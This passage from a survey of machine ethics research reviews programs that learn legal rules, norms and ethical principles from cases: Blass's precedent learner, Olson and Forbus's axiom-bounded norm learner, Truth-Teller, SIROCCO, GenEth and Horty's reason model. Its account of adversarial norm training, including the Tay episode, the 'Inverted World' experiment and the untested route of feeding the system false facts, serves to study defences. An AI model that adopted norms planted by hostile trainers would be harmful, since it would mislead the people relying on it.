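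On first answers, the learned rules did significantly better than everything except two lenient versions of the missing-facts method: the one in the table and one that tolerated a single missing fact, which got 36 right. Blass and Forbus suggest that this is because the program tries every rule, whereas an analogy method picks one precedent at a time and may start with the wrong one. The gains from extra tries support this explanation, since a useful comparison was often among the first few. But a program deciding a new case has no court's answer to check against, so only the first-answer scores are realistic.

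The rules' score of 47 can mislead because the program was counted as correct on a failed claim whenever no rule applied. A program with no rules would have scored 29. Rules made from SAGE's poorer generalizations scored 48, one more than rules made from the improved ones, by getting all 29 failed claims right but only 19 of the successful ones. The successful claims are a better test of whether a program has learned what trespass or battery is, and the learned rules got about a third of those right.

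Single cases were also more valuable than in the 2015 experiment, where every case came with a tidy justification and generalizations outperformed single cases. Many of the real decisions did not resemble any other closely enough to merge, and 11 of the 17 claims that direct analogy decided correctly under the strict standard relied on such an unmerged case. Discarding the single cases would therefore have removed most of the useful precedents.

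Blass's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases*, extends the rule-learning program so that it can argue either side of a case. To argue for one side, the program looks for facts that would lead the learned rules to the outcome that side prefers. Blass calls automating the work of judges and lawyers "questionable to the point of undesirable", and intends the program for people who cannot afford a consultation and want to know whether they have a case worth pursuing.

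## Learned norms limited by moral axioms

Blass's programs learned from court decisions and took each court's verdict as correct. Taylor Olson, who completed a doctorate in Forbus's group in 2025, asked how a system could learn norms from the people around it without accepting the bad ones. Olson's approach uses logic and a mathematical theory of evidence rather than comparisons between cases.

The group moved from judging dilemmas to learning norms partly because most of the norms an artificial assistant needs have little to do with dilemmas. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) gives the example of a voice assistant that announces the weather while its owner is asleep. Norms like this vary between people and change over time, so programmers can't list them all in advance the way MoralDM's developers listed a culture's protected values.

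The other reason is that MoralDM was designed only to match what people choose. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, hold that some moral principles are universal, so a society can be wrong about them. They want a system that adopts a society's conventions but rejects its moral mistakes.

### Why learned moral beliefs might be right only by luck

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it down. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that any system that learns its norms only from other people has the same weakness, even if it happens to learn good ones. The dissertation sets out the argument in full:

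1. Some moral norms are objectively true, such as the norm against harming others. (Olson assumes this without arguing for it.)
2. A system learns this norm only from what its trainers say.
3. The trainers could easily have said the opposite. They might have been internet trolls, or joking, or too tired to label the examples correctly.
4. The same method of learning would then have given the system the opposite belief, although the norm would still be true.
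5. If a method could easily have produced a false belief, a true belief that it produces is true only by luck, and is not knowledge.

The argument's conclusion is that such a system never has moral knowledge. The fifth step comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines a man called Gullible Joe whose friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Joe believes them. Even if the moon were made of cheese, Joe would not know it, because he would have believed his friends either way. A scientist who had tested the moon with instruments would know what it was made of.

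Factual beliefs that come from other people are open to the same objection, but a machine with sensors could check many of them. Olson agrees with David Hume that no observation of how things are can establish how they ought to be. A norm must therefore rest on a more basic norm, and so on until the chain reaches norms that need no further support, which Olson calls moral axioms. People build these axioms into the system, and no training can overturn them.

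The third premise is the most doubtful. It is plausible for a chatbot that learns from whoever messages it, but less plausible for a system trained on a broad sample of humanity, since nearly everyone would have to start approving of murder. Olson says that the argument assumes nothing about the content of any particular norm, but trainers could much more easily have disagreed about eating meat than about murder. The argument therefore supports choosing trainers carefully as well as building in axioms.

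It also seems to deny moral knowledge to a child who has simply learned from a parent that hitting is wrong. Olson comes close to accepting this, writing that a child should work out from the value of a person why hitting is wrong, instead of just learning that it is.

### Recording and combining what people say

Olson's system learns from statements such as "you should not eat in the library". A language program turns each statement into a norm frame, a record with separate slots for the behavior, the context where the norm applies, and the evaluation. The three basic evaluations are obligatory, optional and impermissible. *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, an earlier paper by Olson and Forbus, included a fourth slot for how common the behavior is, since people often do things they shouldn't.

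Separate slots let the system build up a norm as someone talks. In one of Olson's examples, Karli says, "Do not cook peppers with a plastic spatula." The system fills in the behavior and the evaluation, and leaves the context empty. Karli later says that it's fine if her newborn son, who is sensitive to smells, is asleep. Olson adds "Karli's son is sleeping" to the context slot and reads the result as permission to cook while he sleeps. But a norm applies only in the context given in its slot, and this norm is a prohibition, so the frame would forbid the cooking only while the son is asleep, the reverse of what Karli meant. Her exception needs a second frame with "optional" as its evaluation.

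To learn a group's norms, the system has to combine statements from people who disagree and may be insincere. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence that can leave some probability unassigned. Suppose you visit an island and want to know whether its people think you must wear shoes in public. Karli, a resident, tells you in private that you don't have to. Demarcus, who works in a coffee shop, shouts at a customer to put on shoes, but his boss has just scolded him. You judge Karli's statement 90% reliable and Demarcus's 30%.

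If a statement is unreliable, it counts as no evidence at all, not as evidence for the opposite. Multiplying the probabilities gives four possibilities:

| | Karli reliable (0.9) | Karli unreliable (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus reliable (0.3) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Shoes obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus unreliable (0.7) | Shoes not obligatory: 0.63 | No evidence: 0.07 |

The two can't both be reliable, so the method discards the contradiction and divides the other numbers by the remaining 0.73. This gives 0.863 to "not obligatory" and 0.041 to "obligatory", and leaves 0.096 unassigned. The support for "not obligatory" is therefore at least 0.863, and could be as high as 0.959 if all the unassigned probability belonged to it. The system accepts a norm if the average of the two limits is at least 0.9. Here it is 0.911, so the system concludes that the islanders don't consider shoes obligatory.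 It doesn't have to decide whether Karli meant that shoes are optional or forbidden, because the method can assign evidence to the two possibilities together.

The reliability figures are harder to justify. Olson proposes that listeners estimate them by asking how often they themselves would speak sincerely in the same situation. A machine has no such experience, and Olson leaves the problem open. In the main experiment, every statement had a reliability of 0.9, so one unopposed statement is enough for the system to attribute a norm to a whole population, since the limits are 0.9 and 1 and their average is 0.95. Olson acknowledges that this could lead to prejudice, because the system extends the views in the statements it has received to everyone else in the population.

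### When one person's statements conflict

A single person's statements can also conflict, often because the person has changed their mind or is adding an exception. Olson's method for resolving these conflicts depends on how norms extend from one behavior to another. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, an act is obligatory if it happens in every morally acceptable world, and impermissible if it happens in none. Two rules follow:

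- Obligations pass up to more general behaviors. If you must cook vegetables, you must cook. It does not follow that you must cook peppers, because carrots would do.
- Prohibitions pass down to more specific behaviors. If you must not cook vegetables, you must not cook peppers.

Olson treats these inferences as defaults, which hold until a later statement defeats them. Suppose Karli says, "Do not cook vegetables," and later, "You must help me cook vegetables." The system infers that helping her cook vegetables is now obligatory, but that cooking peppers without helping her is still forbidden. It does not need to edit or delete her first statement.

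Other systems often resolve conflicts between norms by favoring the more recent norm or the more specific one. Olson concludes that only favoring the more recent norm resolves real conflicts. For example, "you must cook on Monday" and "helping to cook in the morning is optional" don't conflict on Monday morning, although the second looks like an exception to the first. An obligation to cook doesn't imply an obligation to help.

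The full form of this method might have to check infinitely many possible exceptions, so Olson built a simpler version into SocialBot, a chatbot that tells users about one another's preferences if the person concerned allows it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes this version, which is the group's main work on norms since the dissertation. This version needs a default for behaviors that nobody has mentioned. For sensitive acts, such as sharing medical records, the default is to forbid whatever a person has not permitted.

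If Karli says that the system must share her health conditions with her children and later says, "Do not share my medical records," the broader ban cancels the earlier instruction, so the children no longer get the information. If she says these in the opposite order, the children become an exception to the ban. But a narrow ban still applies after a later, broader permission. If Karli says not to tell her husband about her prescriptions and then says that her medical records may be shared, the system still won't tell him.

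In Olson's test, SocialBot gave the right answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict. The dialogues all used simple sentences and concerned a single kind of act, sharing a preference. SocialBot also treats an obligation as only a permission. If Karli says that SocialBot must share something, it may do so when asked, but it won't on its own initiative.

### From an axiom to a verdict

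None of these methods can tell whether the people who supply the norms are right. For that, the system tries to derive a verdict from an axiom. Olson and Forbus show how this works with one axiom, that harming an agent is impermissible, and a question about kicking a dog:

1. The system sets up a temporary description containing a kick, a dog and someone who does the kicking.
2. It tries to prove that this description includes someone harming an agent, which is the behavior that the axiom forbids.
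3. Its background knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one, so the proof succeeds.
4. Prohibitions pass down to more specific behaviors, so kicking a dog is impermissible.

The system labels this result knowledge, while a norm that rests only on what people say is a belief. When it decides which norms to adopt, it always gives priority to knowledge and uses beliefs only where it has no knowledge. No matter how many people say that kicking dogs is good, the system's verdict stays the same. But no axiom applies to slurping soup straight from the bowl, so if people say that one should do it, the system adopts the norm.

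### The Inverted World

Olson and Forbus tested this design with a task from research on moral development, in which psychologists ask people whether an authority's permission would make an act acceptable. People tend to say yes if the act breaks a convention, such as a boy entering the girls' bathroom, but no if it is a moral wrong, such as hitting one's brother.

The researchers collected 133 descriptions of such acts from earlier studies. Removing duplicates left 34 moral items and 75 conventional ones. They then reversed every evaluation to create the "Inverted World", where people say that one should hit others, talk back to teachers and eat with one's fingers. A system trained on these reversed evaluations passes a moral item if it keeps the original judgment and a conventional item if it adopts the inverted custom.

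| Items | Number | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, resting on a prohibition | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Moral, resting on an obligation | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| All moral items | 34 | 28 | 0 |
| Conventional | 75 | 74 | 75 |

The dissertation lists seven axioms. Six forbid something: restricting someone's freedom, acting unfairly, blocking access to necessary resources, harming an agent, lying, and breaking an agreement. The seventh requires helping others. (The 2023 paper lists five, without those on lying and agreements, but reports the same scores.)

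The system judged 28 moral items correctly and based 26 of those verdicts on the axiom the researchers expected. One of the other two was coercing someone with a gun, which it classed as harm instead of a restriction of freedom. The only convention it failed to adopt was talking back to a teacher, because it found a link between talking back and harm in its knowledge base.

The system was certain to score zero without axioms, since a system that has only testimony can only repeat it. The experiment mainly tests whether the system could connect each act to the right axiom, and the researchers gave it a lot of help. It used a large existing knowledge base, plus 120 facts and 20 rules that Olson added. One of these rules infers that banishing people because of a disability is discrimination. Olson probably wrote such a narrow rule with a test item in mind, which raises the same worry about tailorability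 as the hand-encoded dilemmas in MoralDM's tests.

Where the earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, the researchers also chose the label that fit the axioms. This could have improved both scores, because an act that no axiom covered was more likely to be labeled conventional.

The experiment provides even less information about how well the system combines evidence. With the original evaluations, the system answered all 109 items correctly, with or without axioms. But there were only 133 statements for these items, so most items had just one, and at a reliability of 0.9 one statement was enough to answer correctly.

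### Why the obligation to help failed

All six of the system's moral errors involved the obligation to help. Olson attributes them to the system's inability to infer specific obligations from general ones. From "you must help others", it can infer that you must perform some social action, but not that you must help an injured person. In the logic, the obligation means that people help someone in every morally acceptable world, but not necessarily this particular person.

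The people of the Inverted World say that one should not help someone who is injured. This doesn't contradict the axiom, because a person could obey both by helping somebody else, so the system has no reason to reject the statement. A prohibition on harm leaves no such option, because it rules out every way of harming anyone.

Olson compares this with Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which require or forbid specific acts, and imperfect duties, which leave room for judgment. The duty to help is imperfect because someone has to decide who needs help and how much to give.

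One possible solution is to use narrower axioms, such as "help someone who is unconscious", so that the system could reject advice to leave an unconscious person in the street. But this would require many more axioms, and Olson's defense of building in axioms relies on their being few and very abstract.

Another solution is to have the system consider what would happen if nobody helped. If leaving the person in the street leads to harm, the prohibition on harm might apply. The system would then have to treat allowing harm as doing harm, and people with omission bias disagree with Spranca and colleagues about whether to equate the two. For now, the system is also biased toward inaction, because it can reject advice to do harm but usually can't reject advice not to help.

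### The surgeon's cut

Prohibitions can also be too broad. Surgery involves cutting a person, which is a way of harming them, so the reasoning that protects the dog also makes the operation impermissible. Even if everyone in a community says that surgery is acceptable, the axiom overrides that belief.

Adding an obligation to cure the patient leads to a contradiction. Curing the patient often requires cutting, so cutting is obligatory. Obligations pass up to more general behaviors, so harming is obligatory too. The system can now prove that harming someone is both obligatory and impermissible.

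Olson and Forbus argue that such contradictions are useful because they identify moral dilemmas. A system might settle these dilemmas by comparing degrees of harm, as MoralDM's order-of-magnitude reasoning was meant to do. In the longer run, people can remove a dilemma by changing the world, as they did by inventing anesthesia. Olson adds that it may be better to treat the axioms as sources of reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgment to a human.

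These replies work better for real dilemmas than for routine surgery on a willing patient, which most people don't consider a dilemma. If the system flagged every operation, injection and tooth extraction, its human judge would have a lot to review and would find it harder to spot the real dilemmas.

An axiom's context slot could hold an exception for patients who consent, but that exception would need exceptions of its own, because consent doesn't excuse every harm and some patients are unconscious when they need an operation. Reasoning from cases is meant to reduce this work of refining rules. In the later version of MoralDM, a sufficiently similar precedent could override a rule, but in Olson's system no number of acceptable operations can weaken the axiom against harm. Olson's conclusion lists the surgeon case among the remaining problems.

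### Who chooses the axioms

The luck argument also applies to the axioms. People choose them, and different people might have chosen differently, so a system may have true axioms only because it happened to have the right programmers. Olson raised this objection in 2022, comparing a system that accepts its programmers' axioms to someone who thinks an act is right because God commands it.

The dissertation replies that the axioms should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on the outlook of a particular society. The people who write them should also work behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, choosing principles as if they did not know their own place in society. Olson is not sure that this fully answers the objection.

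The reply shows that axioms could reduce the role of luck, because a small group working carefully on seven sentences is less likely to make serious mistakes than a crowd of strangers on Twitter. But the group's mistakes would be harder to correct, since the system would reject any testimony that contradicted a false axiom.

False facts could also mislead the system. The axiom against harm protects the dog only because the knowledge base classifies a dog as an agent and a kick as harm. Someone who could not teach the system that kicking dogs is good might still teach it that kicks don't hurt them. The Inverted World reversed only evaluations, not facts, so the experiment did not test this kind of attack.

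In an example that Olson and Forbus take from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, some Brahmans in India believe that eating chicken after a funeral is wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their theory to reject this as a moral prohibition, while allowing that it could be a convention. But a system with the same axiom against harm and the Brahmans' beliefs about souls would derive the prohibition, so the two sides could agree on the axiom and disagree only about what happens after death.

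Olson is now exploring Kant's ethics in the hope of finding a procedure that produces moral judgments with little or no human input. Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) turns this idea into a logic. Such a test might not need a list of axioms, but someone would still have to decide which principle a person was acting on. A surgeon's principle could be "cut people open" or "operate on patients who need it and agree to it", and the test might forbid the first and allow the second.

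## Systems that advise from cases or learn principles from them

MoralDM and Olson's system both produce verdicts. Other programs use cases to advise the person making the decision, by finding relevant precedents or pointing out how two dilemmas differ. A third kind uses cases only as training material. It derives a general rule from cases on which ethicists agree, then applies that rule to new ones.

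### Comparing reasons for telling the truth

Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, drew on the revival of casuistry in medical ethics, including a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner first finds a paradigm case for each option, in which that option would be justified, and then compares the new case with the paradigms to see which it most resembles, but Truth-Teller performs only the comparison.

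In one example, Victor, a young lawyer, has never handled the kind of complex transaction that a client needs, and wonders whether to admit it. Terry, who coaches a Little League team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months too old to play. The program receives a formal description of the people, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action, rather than the text of the stories.

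| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to tell the truth | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know of Victor's inexperience; avoiding some unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting an example of honesty for children; upholding the rules of the game |
| Reasons to keep quiet | Money; professional status | A competitive advantage; sparing Sammie distress |

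Truth-Teller then works in four phases:

1. It aligns the reasons. Each reason belongs to a hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The client's right to know and the rules of the game are different reasons, but both come under fairness, so the program pairs them. Setting an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case.
2. It labels each reason by how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case because clients depend on their lawyers more than opposing players depend on a coach.
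3. It selects the similarities and differences worth mentioning.
4. It turns them into a short text.

The text for this pair gives one reason why Victor has the stronger case for honesty, the duty to the client, and three reasons why Terry does: children may learn from the example, staying silent probably brings little advantage, and none of Terry's reasons for honesty are selfish.

The second phase is a form of qualitative reasoning. One reason counts as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is stronger on at least one other label and weaker on none. The program leaves some pairs unranked, such as an altruistic but unprincipled reason and a principled but selfish one.

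The program's selection in the third phase depends on how comparable the dilemmas are. When it compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for a neighbor's address, it reports that the dilemmas are difficult to compare because a life is at stake in only one of them. It lists the less critical reasons in Victor's case instead of weighing the arguments for honesty in the two dilemmas against each other.

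SME would have trouble matching the Victor and Terry cases, because it looks for identical predicates and the two stories share few. Truth-Teller can match them because its developers had already classified the reasons. That classification also gives the developers a lot of influence over what counts as similar.

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 20 of the program's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. They mixed in two comparisons written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, and didn't tell the ethicists which were which. The ethicists graded each text from 1 to 10, as if it were an undergraduate's short answer.

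| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the ethicists graded five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases together, as a set. Seeing several comparisons of the same case may have helped them notice that the program adjusts to context.

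The human texts had higher scores on average, though two of the program's texts outscored one of them on all three measures. Two human texts are too few for a reliable comparison, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. Strong, one of the five graders, was probably sympathetic to the general approach.

The graders' comments are more informative than the averages. Several objected that the program's output never covered how a dilemma would change if the facts were different. Several also questioned its abstract matches. One doubted that "producing benefit" usefully connected gaining professional status with making money. McLaren and Ashley concede that people may usually think in terms of exact matches between reasons.

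### Principles defined by their applications

Truth-Teller's descriptions already include the reasons that apply to each case. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, helps people find which principles apply. It uses the ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers and the published opinions of the society's ethics board.

Suppose an engineer inspects a client's building and finds it unsafe, but the client asks the engineer to keep this secret. The code requires engineers to put public safety first and to protect their clients' confidences. It doesn't specify how serious a danger must be before safety overrides confidentiality, or whom the engineer should warn.

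In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argues that this gap between abstract principles and concrete facts makes it difficult, if not impossible, to define principles precisely enough to apply them by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case. If the board rules that the engineer should have warned the tenants, and cites the danger of collapse as the reason public safety came first, it gives one example of what that principle means.

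McLaren calls this defining a principle extensionally, by its instances, rather than intensionally, by a general condition. For example, "a number with exactly two divisors" defines a prime intensionally, while 2, 3, 5 and 7 are the start of an extensional definition. Mathematicians can use the condition to check whether 11 is prime, but when a principle has only a list of instances, someone has to judge whether a new case is similar enough to them.

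A SIROCCO user describes the new case in a restricted language, as a sequence of standard event types. The program first finds stored cases that share events with the new one, then compares the structure of the most promising ones, including the order of events. These two stages resemble those of MAC/FAC. SIROCCO then follows the links the board made in those cases and suggests provisions of the code and other past cases that may be relevant.

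McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked the information about how the board had connected principles with facts. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new case. It also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. The first comparison is more important because it shows that the board's explanations helped, and not just the descriptions of what happened.

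Material counted as relevant if the board itself had cited it. This standard doesn't rely on graders' impressions, which the Truth-Teller study used, but it may be too strict, since the board could have overlooked a useful precedent. It also doesn't measure whether the program helps anyone reach a better decision, because two precedents can be equally relevant to the unsafe building and support opposite conclusions.

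Neither program gives a verdict, and McLaren's view of principles helps to explain why. If no one can apply a principle by deduction, finding the right provision doesn't establish what the engineer should do. McLaren and Ashley write that people in practical ethics and law must support their decisions with arguments, because formal methods can't derive correct answers. McLaren opens his later chapter, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), by asking how machines can support people in ethical reasoning, "or even more significantly replace" them. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are meant to support people. McLaren also planned to base a tutor for ethics students on one of the programs, and students learn little about arguing from a program that gives them the answer.

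### Learning when one duty outweighs another

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted principles that a machine could act on. Their website, Machine Ethics, describes a process that starts with cases where people generally agree on which action is better and ends with a principle built into a working system.

MedEthEx, an early program by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, advised on a single type of medical dilemma, in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy can conflict in such cases. They report that this type of dilemma has 18 possible combinations of the duties, and that the program needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered the rest. Under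 this principle, the worker should try again only if the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit.

GenEth extends the method to any type of dilemma. Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate it with a car that can take control from its driver. An ethicist scores each option on each duty, with positive numbers for satisfying the duty and negative numbers for violating it. GenEth then subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one.

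| Situation | Better option | Preventing collisions | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy | Keeping to the speed limit | Preventing harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to a hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
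| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with another vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and hasn't braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The first two cases involve only the first three duties, so they are short enough to follow by hand:

1. In the first case, taking control scores (+1, −1, −1) and leaving control scores (+1, −1, +1). Leaving control is better, so the difference is (0, 0, +2).
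2. GenEth reverses the signs to get an example of a worse option, (0, 0, −2). The principle must accept the first set of numbers and reject the second.
3. It starts with a principle that accepts everything, because every difference only has to be at least −2, the lowest possible value. It then raises these minimums until the principle rejects the bad example. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough.
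4. In the second case, taking control scores (+1, +1, −1) and leaving control scores (+1, −1, +1). Taking control is better, and the difference is (0, +2, −2). The existing principle rejects this, because autonomy is below −1, and accepts the reverse, (0, −2, +2). Both answers are wrong.
5. GenEth therefore learns a principle with two alternatives. One option is better than another if its difference for staying in lane is at least +1, or if its differences for staying in lane and autonomy are both at least −1.

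In plain terms, the car should respect the driver's autonomy unless this means staying in the lane less well. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit every example. After all six cases, the learned principle prefers an option if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It is better for staying in lane, by at least 1 point.
- It is better for preventing collisions, by at least 1 point.
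- It is better for preventing harm, by at least 1 point.
- It is better for keeping to the speed limit, by at least 1 point, and at most 1 point worse for preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse for each of staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

The fourth condition applies to the reckless driver but not to the one heading for the hospital, because taking control in the hospital case would improve the car's speed by 2 points but be 2 points worse for preventing harm.

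Anderson and Anderson favor such rules over a fixed weight for each duty, citing their earlier proof that weights can't capture some relationships between duties. The six driving cases don't need such rules, however, because weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table's columns, give the better option the higher total in each one.

The learned principle also has a serious gap. In the sixth case, the driver can't change lanes. Suppose instead that the car could swerve around the person, and that swerving scored 2 points worse than staying on keeping to the lane but 2 points better on preventing harm. Swerving would then be better than staying under the third condition, and staying would be better than swerving under the first, so GenEth would rank the two as equal.

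None of the six cases set lane discipline against a person's safety, so GenEth had no information about which matters more. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything a driving system must do, and that further cases would refine the principle. Adding the swerve as a case would fix this gap. But the ethicists could agree on all six verdicts and still reject the principle GenEth derived from them, so someone has to look for such gaps before a car uses the principle.

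### Checking the principles against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On each question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

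One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four gave the same answer as the program 95 times out of 112 (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%.

Seventeen of the 28 questions were also training cases. GenEth's principles always reproduce the verdicts in their training cases, so these questions tested only whether other ethicists shared those verdicts. The other 11 tested whether the principles extend to new cases. One involved a driver who was only mildly exceeding the speed limit, and another repeated the hay bale case without the vehicle behind.

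Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve agreement. The ethicists read a description of each situation, whereas the program used duty scores. Emphasizing what the scores record might improve agreement, but it would also make the ethicists less likely to notice anything the scores leave out.

The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering a refused treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons designed MedEthEx. The Andersons respond that an autonomous system is less likely to work in such a sensitive area. They also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, and that people will agree more easily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another.

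### What remains of a case

| Program | What it keeps from a case | What it produces for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| MoralDM | The full description and the verdict | A verdict |
| Truth-Teller | The people, their relationships and the reasons for each action | Arguments based on a comparison with another case |
| SIROCCO | The sequence of events and the board's links between facts, principles and precedents | Provisions and precedents to consider |
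| GenEth | Differences in duty scores and the better option | A verdict from a learned principle |

Duty scores discard the most information about a case. Suppose an ethicist gives telling the truth +1 for fairness and −1 for benefit in both Victor's and Terry's cases, and gives silence the opposite scores. If honesty is the better option in both, subtracting silence's scores from honesty's gives (+2, −2) each time, and GenEth can't tell the cases apart. The scores don't record that Victor owes honesty to a client who depends on him, while Terry owes it to the opposing teams, which is the difference Truth-Teller's comparison relies on.

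The scores can also hide odd judgments. In the hay bale case, the two options differ by 4 points for preventing harm to people, but by only 2 in the case of the driver about to hit someone. The risk of a rear-end collision therefore counts as twice as serious as running a person over. This made no difference to the learned principle, which requires a difference of only 1 point, but it could matter if a later case raised that minimum.

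GenEth can detect when its scores are too crude. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it flags a contradiction and prompts for a new feature or a wider range of scores. The restaurant dilemmas would trigger this check if the only duties were to prevent deaths and not to cause them, because throwing the bomb and throwing the guest would get the same scores. An ethicist would then have to supply a feature that distinguishes the two, such as whether the act uses someone as a means.

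GenEth's check works only when the verdicts differ. If ethicists want the truth told in both Victor's and Terry's cases, GenEth will never prompt them to say what distinguishes the two, even if the distinction would decide a third case.

Anderson and Anderson defend the reduction as the purpose of their method, since they want to isolate what is ethically relevant and argue that case-based reasoning wouldn't do this. They treat time and probability as factors in a duty's score, so another part of the system would have to account for them before the principle is applied. GenEth also records which cases led to each condition, so a system can cite them when it explains a decision.

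The 2025 survey *Computational Machine Ethics* defines the field as building ethical considerations into machines' decisions, and classifies work by source, decision and evaluation. GenEth fits this scheme easily. Its source is the ethicists' verdicts, it makes decisions using its learned principle, and its evaluation is the test with five ethicists. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO fit less well because they leave the decision to a person.

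When a system leaves the decision to a person, that person can catch its mistakes. The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller could see a doubtful match in the text and discount it. If a car used the six-case principle to choose between staying in its lane and avoiding a pedestrian, no one would check the decision before the car acted.

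## Past decisions as binding precedents

Courts in common-law countries have to decide new cases consistently with earlier ones, but they don't measure how similar the cases are. A judge who wants to depart from a precedent has to point to a difference that matters. The philosopher John Horty's reason model defines precisely what this kind of consistency requires. It treats each past decision as a ranking of reasons and allows a later decision only if it doesn't contradict the existing rankings. Horty and Ilaria Canavotto have proposed that machines could acquire norms in the same way.

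### How a decision ranks reasons

Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon developed the model from a proposal by the legal theorist Grant Lamond. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), gives these definitions:

- A situation is a set of factors, each of which favors one of two sides.
- A reason is a set of factors that all favor the same side. Adding factors to a reason never makes it weaker.
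- A case consists of a situation, an outcome, and the reason for the outcome. The reason must hold in the situation, but it need not include every factor on the winning side.
- A decision ranks its reason above any combination of the losing side's factors in that case. Formally, if the situation is X and the winning reason is R, then U < V whenever U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V, where U is a reason for the losing side and V a reason for the winning side.
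- If the past cases are consistent, a new decision must keep them so. No reason may end up ranked both above and below another.

Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way, they find an injured stranger, with nobody else around. They break the promise to help, and give the stranger's injury as their reason. This decision ranks the injury, alone or combined with anything else that favors helping, above the promise. The table shows what this precedent allows in three later cases.

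| Later case | Reasons to help | Reasons to keep the promise | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse injury | Injured, nobody else around, life in danger | Promise | Only helping |
| Other people nearby | Injured | Promise | Only helping |
| Friend needs medicine | Injured, nobody else around | Promise, friend is waiting for medicine | Either |

In the case with the worse injury, the promise is the only possible reason for going to lunch. Deciding to go for that reason would rank the promise above every reason to help, including the injury by itself. That would contradict the precedent, which already ranks the injury above the promise.

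The second case shows why the stated reason matters. The only reason given for the original decision was the stranger's injury, so the decision still applies when other people could help. If the reason had been that the stranger was injured and nobody else was around, the second case would be open. *From Cases to Decisions through ASP* (Chroust, 2025) describes an older theory, the result model, which compares only the facts and so would leave the second case open whatever the stated reason.

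In the third case, the precedent doesn't rank the injury against a promise combined with a need for medicine. Someone can therefore keep the promise without contradicting the precedent, which lawyers call distinguishing it. They must cite the need for medicine, however, because citing the promise alone would again rank the promise above the injury.

Their decision becomes a precedent too. Suppose they keep the promise because of the promise and the medicine. If a later case has the same factors but the stranger's life is also in danger, people may still choose to help, as long as they cite the danger as a reason.

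One could also describe this process as revising a rule, so that "Help the injured even if it means breaking a promise" gains the exception "unless someone is waiting for medicine." In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that two such models of precedent are equivalent, but he prefers to think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons.

### The same cases in SME

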